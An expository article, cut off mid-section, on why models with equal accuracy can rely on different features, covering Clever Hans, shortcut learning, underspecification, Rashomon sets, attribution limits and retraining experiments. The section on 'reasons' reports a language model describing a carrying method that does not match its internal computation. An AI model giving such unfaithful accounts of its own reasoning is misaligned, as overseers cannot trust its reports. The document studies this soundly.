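# Why accuracy can stay flat while an AI system's reasons for its decisions change

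## What accuracy measures and what it means to rely on a feature

The accuracy of a machine-learning model is the share of test cases it gets right. It does not show which properties of the input the model used, so two models with the same accuracy can fail on different cases once conditions change. The usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. His owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to add, read and work out dates, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none.

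*Clever Hans* (1907), by Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, he was correct in 8% of 49. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners were unknowingly bending forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerking their heads upward at the right count, which stopped it. Pfungst checked this by giving the cue on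 purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

In an ordinary show the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. A horse that could add and a horse that watched for the questioner's head movement would have tapped the same numbers, so more shows could not have shown which one Hans was. Pfungst had to separate the cue from the correct answer, and his early attempts show how easily that goes wrong. Von Osten at first agreed only to small blinders. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans saw nothing, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual cue.

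An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions. Developers usually get this data by setting aside a random part of the dataset before training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write a model's expected error on such data as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, X an input, Y its correct label and ℓ the penalty for the model's answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is 1 − R(f). E is an average over the training distribution, so a good test score is evidence only of good average performance on future data of the same kind. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives.

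A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as a word, a texture, a hospital tag or a patient's age. Reliance is how much the model's outputs change when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. A model's decision basis is the set of features it relies on and the rule it uses to combine them. A reliance shift is a change in decision basis between two models or two versions of one model. A shortcut is a feature or rule that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to be used. For Hans, the shortcut was the head movement, and the blinders tested how much he relied on it.

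### Two models with the same score

In a simple example, a label is yes or no with equal frequency, and two features each match it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Model A always gives the answer indicated by the first feature, and model B always gives the answer indicated by the second.

| | Second feature matches the label | Second feature does not |
|---|---|---|
| First feature matches the label | 81% (both models right) | 9% (only A right) |
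| First feature does not | 9% (only B right) | 1% (both models wrong) |

Both models score 90%, but they give different answers on 18% of cases. A alone is right on 9% and B alone is right on another 9%, so the disagreements don't affect which model scores higher. If the second feature becomes random, A stays at 90% and B falls to 50%. This could happen if the feature were a tag that one hospital prints on its scans systematically and another prints arbitrarily.

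A rule that uses both features is no more accurate than one that uses either alone, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer A, B or any mixture of the two. Any sensible rule follows the features when they agree. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so every way of breaking the tie leaves the score at 90%.

Comparing A's and B's answers case by case on in-distribution data shows that they differ. If both features matched the label perfectly, however, A and B would agree on every in-distribution case, so no in-distribution test of any size could tell them apart. Changing the second feature alone would still flip B's answer but not A's.

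A and B might be two models from the same training procedure, or one model before and after an alteration, such as further training or compression, that leaves reported accuracy at 90%. Both cases are reliance shifts. Drift in the inputs is not. If B stays fixed and the second feature becomes random, accuracy drops by 40 points, but the basis for B's decisions is unchanged, and the new data only reveal it. A team that monitors only accuracy will notice the drift but miss the alteration.

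### Finding the decision basis

Researchers use behavioral probes, also called stress tests, to infer a model's reliance on a feature from its outputs on selected or edited inputs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types. A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some feature and scores each part, as fairness researchers do with skin type. In the example, B scores 100% where the second feature matches the label and 0% where it does not, while A scores 90% in both parts. A shifted evaluation scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs with added noise or images from another instrument. A contrastive evaluation compares the model's outputs on an original input and edited copies of it, to check whether an edit that should not matter changes the output. This type comes closest to measuring reliance as defined above. A stratified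 evaluation needs cases where the features differ, and there are none if two features match perfectly. Every behavioral probe also requires someone to suspect the right feature. Pfungst, for example, tested sight first and planned to test hearing, smell and touch if that failed.

Interpretability methods examine the model's computation. Feature attribution, as defined in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), splits a single prediction into one contribution per feature. According to the survey, most such scores describe associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and they equal the effect of changing the feature only under assumptions that users rarely state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether they contain some information, which the model may or may not use. In a vision model that counts objects,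 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count accurately from the object regions in the final layer, even though those regions had no causal influence on the answer there. In the middle layers, the same regions influenced the answer, but probes could barely read the count from them. Interventions test whether the model uses an internal activation by changing it and recording what happens to the output. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the language model Claude answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but answered Sacramento when researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt, because several different circuits can produce the same effect, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability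 Claims to Generalise* (2026).

Examining a model's internals might uncover a reliance nobody thought to test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, noting that two models can behave identically through different mechanisms, one sound and one brittle, and get the same benchmark score. But they also give an example in which ambiguity in the data makes the internals ambiguous too. Suppose that in a translation model's training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron drives the choice of the masculine article. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would be harmless. Researchers can't tell which from sentences in that text. They need sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not, and a behavioral probe would need the same inputs.

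*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) used both approaches on medical speech recordings. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on five public datasets, sometimes on full recordings and sometimes only on the stretches in which nobody speaks. On TORGO, a dataset for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, one set of acoustic measurements gave an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.82 from full recordings and 0.90 from the silences. On one of the Parkinson's datasets, however, the silences gave 0.59 and the full recordings 0.74. A classifier trained on silence shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the classifier trained on speech relies on it. To examine reliance, Jouaiti and Ma used Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, which ranked loudness highest on TORGO. Loudness may reflect little more than the distance to the microphone.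 When they equalised it across recordings, the score barely changed, at 0.83, but the attributions shifted to the variability of vocal resonances and another spectral measure. TORGO has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test split, so the closeness of the two scores should not carry much weight.

### Three meanings of "reasons"

When people ask for a model's reasons, they may mean the features it relies on, the internal computation that turns those features into an answer, or the explanation it states. These can differ even for a simple sum. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude answers 95. It presumably relies on the digits, since changing one of them ought to change the answer. Anthropic found that one path inside the model estimates the rough size of the total while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the model combines the results. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude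 describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A pocket calculator relies on the same digits but computes the sum in yet another way, so systems can share a decision basis even when their internal computations have little in common.

The stated explanation is the easiest of these to obtain, but it is weak evidence about the others. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) observes that the explanation comes from a further computation that runs after the answer. That computation need not use whatever produced the answer. Researchers therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect the decision process, from plausible ones, which only sound reasonable.

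Stated reasons do carry some information about a model's behavior, though. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a language model's behavior with and without its explanations, and in the best cases the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had language models pick one candidate from several and name a fact missing from a rival's profile, then added that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). A second group of models did not show the effect, possibly because the sample was too small. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had complained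 about than when it was added elsewhere. The complaint therefore seems to be better evidence of where the model is easy to sway than of why.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source (in-distribution data). Shortcuts work on both but fail when the data shift. The intended solution also works on shifted data.

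"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same placement accurately, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. It could also have classified the original images by shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on images like the training ones, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned this location rule.

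On this account, a model learns a shortcut when its data contain a feature that predicts the label and training leads the model to use it. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and collecting more photographs of the same sort keeps the correlation intact. Training rewards the use of any feature that is sufficient to separate the labels, even if it has little to do with being a cow. Which of these features the model learns depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimiser, because together they make some rules easier to learn than others. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that even foundation models with billions of parameters pick up spurious features. Geirhos and colleagues think observers overlook shortcuts because they take human-like performance as a sign of a human-like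 strategy, as von Osten did with his horse.

One of their examples has since been disputed. They report that standard image networks label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant, and so rely on texture over shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that in such composites the texture fills the background as well as the animal and carries fragments of shape with it. They took ordinary photographs and suppressed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into small squares and shuffling them. Human viewers kept 76% under the same shuffling. A network can therefore prefer texture when two cues conflict but depend on it little in normal pictures, and that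 dependence is what matters for predicting failure. However, some of the accuracy lost to shuffling may be due to the shuffled photographs looking unlike anything in the training data.

Nor is there one agreed definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that works in-distribution and fails under shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. They propose a fourth, built on pairs of inputs. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the digits come in two colors that mostly go with the answer. Collect pairs that differ in color but belong to the same digit class, and pairs that share a color but differ in digit class. For each collection, let S be the share of pairs to which the model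 gives the same answer, minus the share that truly have the same label. Color is a shortcut relative to digit class if S(color) < S(digit), where each S takes its name from the feature that differs within the pairs. The size of the bias is

(S(digit) − S(color)) / 2.

A model that relies only on color has S(color) = 0 − 1 = −1 and S(digit) = 1 − 0 = 1, so its bias is 1. A model that relies only on the digit has 0 for both, so its bias is 0. If color and digit class always go together, there are no such pairs to collect and the bias is undefined. This corresponds to the perfect-match case in the worked example.

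### Forced and underspecified failures

Some models rely on a shortcut because the best possible in-distribution predictor has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call these failures structural and cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that is not in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. In actual use, the classifier would help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the ink.

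In an underspecified failure, a sound model scores as well as the unsound one, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Both belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily. The stars and moons example is an underspecified failure because a rule based on shape would have been as accurate.

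Changing one number in the two-feature example turns it from one kind into the other. Suppose the first feature is the sound one. When both features match the label 90% of the time, A and B tie, and the choice between them is underspecified. If the second feature's match rises to 95%, the most accurate rule is model B, which follows the second feature whenever the two disagree. B now scores 95% and A 90%, so a developer who selects on accuracy will pick B, even though its accuracy drops to 50% when the second feature turns random.

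Retraining helps distinguish failures forced by the data from those due to underspecification. Models trained in the same way should all share a forced failure, but if the failure is due to underspecification, they should score alike in-distribution and vary on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this variation by changing little more than the random seed. Removing a forced shortcut requires different data or some loss of in-distribution accuracy, which a developer may find hard to justify on the usual benchmark. If the problem is underspecification, the developer can use a stress test to choose a sound model without losing accuracy, provided that training has produced one and somebody knows which feature to test.

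## Theory: why equal accuracy leaves the decision basis open

### How often equally accurate models can disagree

When two models give different answers to the same case, at least one of them is wrong. A model with accuracy a is wrong on a fraction 1 − a of cases, so two such models can disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of cases. They reach this limit only if they never err on the same case. In the two-feature example, the limit is 20%, but the models disagree on only 18% of cases because both are wrong on the same 1%, which the limit includes twice.

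At 99% accuracy the limit falls to 2%. If the second model can be less accurate by up to ε, the limit is 2(1 − a) + ε. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a bound on this kind of disagreement. They measure it by discrepancy, the largest number of predictions that can change when a developer swaps a baseline classifier for a single competitor of nearly equal accuracy. They also define ambiguity, the number of predictions that change under at least one competitor. High accuracy does not limit ambiguity in the same way. A hundred models could each be 99% accurate and each err on a different 1% of cases, and then no case would get the same answer from all of them. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarizes their results on criminal records related to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk of reoffending. A competitor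 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it on over 17% of predictions, and 44% of predictions depended on which model the developer picked.

The bound applies only to answers on in-distribution cases. If new data make some kinds of case up to k times as common as before, disagreement can reach 2k(1 − a), which is 20% for models with 99% accuracy and k = 10. No finite k exists for cases that never occurred in the original source, so the bound does not limit disagreement on them. It also does not limit how much the models differ in the features they rely on, since models that rely on different features can still agree on every in-distribution case.

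### Reliance across a set of good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, ask how much reliance can vary among accurate models. They start from the Rashomon set, which they write as

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε}.

Here F is the class of models under consideration, Z a random case with its label, L the loss and ε the tolerance. The reference model f_ref can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film Rashomon, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

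To measure one model's reliance on a feature, they replace the feature's value in each case with the value from another case picked at random, and leave the label and the other features alone. The feature keeps its usual spread of values but no longer carries any information about the label. Model reliance compares the expected loss after this replacement, e_switch, with the ordinary expected loss, e_orig. Fisher and colleagues mostly use the ratio of the two, so that 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. They also give a version based on the difference,

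MR(f) = e_switch(f) − e_orig(f),

which still works for a model that makes no errors, where the ratio would divide by zero.

Model reliance is slightly narrower than reliance as defined earlier, since it counts a change in output only where the change affects the loss. It also differs from what analysts measure when they remove a feature, retrain and check whether accuracy drops. That procedure compares two models, and the retrained one may use a correlated feature instead. If accuracy stays the same, a model can be equally accurate without the feature, but the original model may still have depended on it.

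Model class reliance is the lowest and highest model reliance within the Rashomon set:

[MCR−, MCR+] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in R(ε).

If MCR+ is low, no accurate model in the class depends much on the feature, and developers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If MCR− is high, every accurate model depends heavily on it. When the interval between MCR− and MCR+ is wide, accurate models can differ greatly in how much they depend on the feature. The interval holds for any training algorithm, but it doesn't show which model a particular algorithm will return.

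Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS itself, whose formula they could not inspect. They fitted a flexible class of models to predict its scores and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one model in the class imitates COMPAS accurately and relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

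Computing the interval is practical for linear models and feasible for some kernel models, but Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for neural networks. Experiments can still establish a minimum width. Every accurate network a researcher finds has a reliance value inside the interval, so the interval is at least as wide as the spread of those values.

### A worked example with correlated features

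Let x1 and x2 be two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and let the correct answer be y = x1. Consider the models

f(x) = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, with w between 0 and 1.

The error on a single case is (1 − w)(x2 − x1). The variance of x2 − x1 is 1 + 1 − 2(0.99) = 0.02, so the expected squared error is 0.02(1 − w)². A model that uses x2 alone (w = 0) therefore has an expected squared error of 0.02, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0.

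Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a formula for a linear model's reliance on feature j, using the difference version:

MR_j = 2β_j [Cov(Y, X_j) − Σ β_i Cov(X_i, X_j)],

where the β's are the model's coefficients and the sum runs over all the other features. In the example, reliance on x1 comes to 2w(0.01 + 0.99w) and reliance on x2 to 1.98(1 − w)².

| Model | Error now | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Error if the correlation vanishes |
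|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only (w = 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix (w = 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| x2 only (w = 0) | 0.02 | 0 | 1.98 | 2 |

With the perfect model as reference and a tolerance of 0.02, all of these mixtures belong to the Rashomon set. Their reliance on x1 ranges from 0 to 2, and their reliance on x2 from 0 to 1.98. If the correlation vanishes, the variance of x2 − x1 rises to 2, and so does the error of the model that uses x2 alone. This error is a hundred times the model's in-distribution error and higher than the error from always predicting 0.

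A stricter tolerance narrows the range. At 0.005, only models with w of at least 0.5 qualify. But a strict tolerance is hard to apply because labels usually contain noise. If y is x1 plus independent noise of variance 1, the errors of the two extreme models become 1.00 and 1.02, and a test set of a few hundred cases may be too small to tell them apart.

The ratio version of reliance on x2 equals 100 for every w below 1, so it is the same for a model that barely uses x2 and one that uses nothing else. Dong and Rudin also set the tolerance as a percentage of the best model's loss, so when that loss is zero, their Rashomon set contains only perfect models. But they track reliance on all features jointly, which reveals trade-offs that separate intervals would miss. For example, when two features are highly correlated, one may matter only in models where the other does not.

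D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in linear models of real genetic data. Some genetic variants are so highly correlated that a model can substitute one for another. To predict pressure inside the eye, they sorted variants from the UK Biobank into 129 clusters and trained 1,000 models, each on a different random selection of one variant per cluster. The training data came from 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity. The models performed about equally well on 9,662 other people from that group, but their performance varied far more on 14,898 people outside it. A model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). The variants that a standard software tool selected did slightly better than the random selections in the British group and no better outside it.

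### More parameters than the data can determine

This freedom can also arise without correlated inputs. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of the standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Yet the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure returns depends on its starting guess for D.

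Many neural networks have more parameters than training cases, and D'Amour and colleagues analyze what follows from this in a simplified network,

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

The input x has d components and is drawn uniformly from a sphere, and the correct answer is a linear function of x. The input passes through N neurons with activation function σ and fixed random weights W. Training adjusts only the output weights θ. If there are more neurons than training cases, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and training arrives at the smallest one.

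D'Amour and colleagues then let the number of neurons, training cases and input dimensions grow without limit in fixed proportions. In this limit, any two independent draws of W give models with the same in-distribution error, but the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows. The researchers then add the same small vector to every test input, choosing it to raise one model's error. That model's error roughly triples, while the error of a model with independently drawn weights hardly changes. Simulations with 80 input dimensions agree with the formulas.

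This result covers squared error in a network whose hidden weights are not trained, and it requires someone who knows those weights to choose the shift. These models provably have a weak direction, but ordinary changes in the data may never push inputs that way. The weak direction also depends on the random draw, so a model can pass a stress test built around another model's weakness and still be just as weak in a different direction.

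### Why training often picks the shortcut

Training is more likely to produce some models in the Rashomon set than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They encoded both features in a 100-component input and varied the shortcut's availability by amplifying its signal. They defined bias as how much more a model relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

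When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, they relied on it too heavily even when it was only 85% predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Hermann and colleagues then turned the two features into the colors of a circle and a square. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its color was less predictive. This may help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

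The theoretical explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analyzing training in very wide networks. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training, so the course of training can be calculated. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently, each at its own speed. With squared error, the unlearned part of pattern i after time t is proportional to exp(−ηλ_i t), where λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue and η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network still has 63% of the slower pattern left to learn when it has learned 99% of the faster one.

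Hermann and colleagues calculate how a network's predictions respond when they rescale each feature. They define availability bias as greater sensitivity to the more available feature, and prove that a linear network has no such bias. Its kernel has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant. Their measure does not depend on such constants, so the measured sensitivity is zero for both features.

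For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, there are two such patterns, and rescaling a feature changes their mix. The difference in sensitivity between the features then has the sign of

a1²μ1² − a2²μ2²,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more available one. Enough amplification can also outweigh lower predictivity. For features that match the label 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so on this formula the weaker feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not how much it affects actual decisions.

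The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and two classes of equal size, with almost no variation within each class. It also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that a shortcut can dominate even in a linear network. In their setting the data form clusters. Most training cases belong to large clusters in which the shortcut matches the label, and the exceptions form small ones. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their patterns first. The imbalance can also persist after training. If the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, the trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of

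π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²),

apart from its sign. Here π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k the distance of its center from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 45% of the data each and two hold 5% each, all with m = 1. With v = 0.1, the large clusters get a weight of 0.82 and the small ones 0.33. With v = 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98.

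These theorems are compatible. Hermann and colleagues assume almost no variance within classes, and Lim and colleagues point out that under this assumption cluster size stops affecting the final weights. The papers also study different causes, since Hermann and colleagues vary how strongly a feature appears in the input, while Lim and colleagues vary how many cases support it. Finally, Hermann and colleagues count only departures from an optimal classifier as bias in their experiments. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the best linear fit under squared error, so a network that reaches them is optimal for its model class.

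Despite Hermann and colleagues' theorem, linear networks can still rely on shortcuts, because real data vary within clusters. Even where that variation is very small, the large clusters' patterns in the numerical example have eigenvalues about nine times as large. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a network that depends mostly on the shortcut.

Lim and colleagues also test a rival explanation, that the shortcut dominates because cross-entropy training tends to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. They prove that a strong penalty on large outputs, which removes this tendency, leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, where the shortcut can still dominate. Their evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of birds and of faces, the shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than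 the true labels did. However, the researchers had picked those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes a good match less surprising.

### What attribution scores can't settle

Accuracy doesn't show which features a model relies on, so a developer might turn to feature attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular family of these methods can do no better than guessing about how a model responds to changes in a feature. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which may be a single blank input or the whole training set. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature gets the score that its contribution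 would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model ignores a certain feature near a given input or responds to it. The user sees only the attribution and applies some decision rule to it. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "ignores" across all models that do ignore the feature, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "responds" across all models that respond in the specified way. The theorem states that

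specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, so it already reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as rising and falling.

The theorem has two further premises. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about, and the baseline must include some of those values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviors with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

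A model with a single feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Now take three models with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

- One rises to 1 by the halfway point and stays there, so a small change near the input does nothing.
- One rises steadily, so a small increase in the feature raises the output.
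- One rises to 2 by the halfway point and then falls back to 1, so a small increase lowers the output.

All three get an attribution of 1. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions because they differ far away from it. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore cannot tell from SHAP values alone whether local reliance has changed, even if the values are identical.

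The theorem covers the worst case, because the user's rule has to work for every model in the class. It leaves open whether trained networks are easier to read, which experiments would have to test. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove one average-case result. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time.

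The theorem does not apply to some cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. If the user asks only about extremely small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at the input) is the right answer, while complete and linear methods can still fail. An attribution can also be correct for a different question than the one the user has in mind. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly how far the output moves between the baseline and the input, and it misleads only users who think it describes the model's behavior close to the input.

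A user can find out how the model responds to a feature by changing that feature and running the model again. In the correlated-features example, raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed changes the output by 1 − w, so two runs reveal a difference that barely showed up in accuracy. Such queries work better than attributions because they test the model in the region the question is about, while an attribution mixes the model's behavior there with its behavior at the baseline.

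For nonlinear models, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough when the output cannot change faster than some rate L. Suppose the output is zero throughout an interval of width δ if the model ignores the feature, and reaches at least ε somewhere in the interval if it does not. An output that reaches ε can't return to zero immediately, so a random query detects it with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). After n queries the user has detected the response with probability

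1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the user has to vary together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90%, so brute force is practical only for a user who already has a short list of suspects.

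## Retraining experiments: same data, same accuracy, different reliance

Theory shows that equally accurate models can rely on different features, and retraining experiments test whether ordinary training produces such models. Researchers run one training pipeline many times on the same data and change only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines details such as a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers then check that the resulting models score about the same on held-out data, and compare them on behavioral probes.

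D'Amour and colleagues applied this design to photographs, medical images, text and hospital records. For each set of models, they measured how widely the probe scores spread and whether ordinary accuracy predicted them. They also tested whether the differences were systematic or only random variation from a limited number of test cases. The spread matters more than the average, because a failure that the data make unavoidable should appear in every copy. Their genetic risk scores, described above, fit the same design, except that the choice of genetic variants changes instead of the seed.

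### Photographs and retinal scans

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet (fine-tuning). They then tested every copy on distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

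| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of accuracy among the ResNet copies is over twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on the originals. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated photographs, but only half a point apart on the originals. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's accuracy on the originals and its accuracy on distorted photographs, although with only 50 copies they could have missed a modest one.

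The ObjectNet scores vary much less. The researchers compared the variation with what they would expect if errors were distributed randomly among the copies. It was clearly larger than expected on ObjectNet but not on ImageNet, so some copies were better than others at classifying the unfamiliar photographs. On average, two ResNet copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs, a third of the 48% maximum possible at their accuracy, and on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because two models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

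In the medical example, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, each with a different seed. The copies' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Smaller test sets produce more variation, and only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that accounted for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Calibration is the match between the risk a model predicts and the share of patients who turn out to have the disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one.

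A similar experiment with ten skin-condition classifiers was less conclusive. The researchers checked four skin types for unusually large variation between copies and found it in one (p = 0.03). In four checks, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time.

### Changing one feature and recording the output

An experiment on hospital records comes closer to measuring reliance than the test on pixelated photographs, where a low score does not show which features are responsible. D'Amour and colleagues edited particular features in the records and recorded how the model's output changed. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 copies on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from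 one time step to the next. The copies scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main performance measure, a normalized area under the precision-recall curve.

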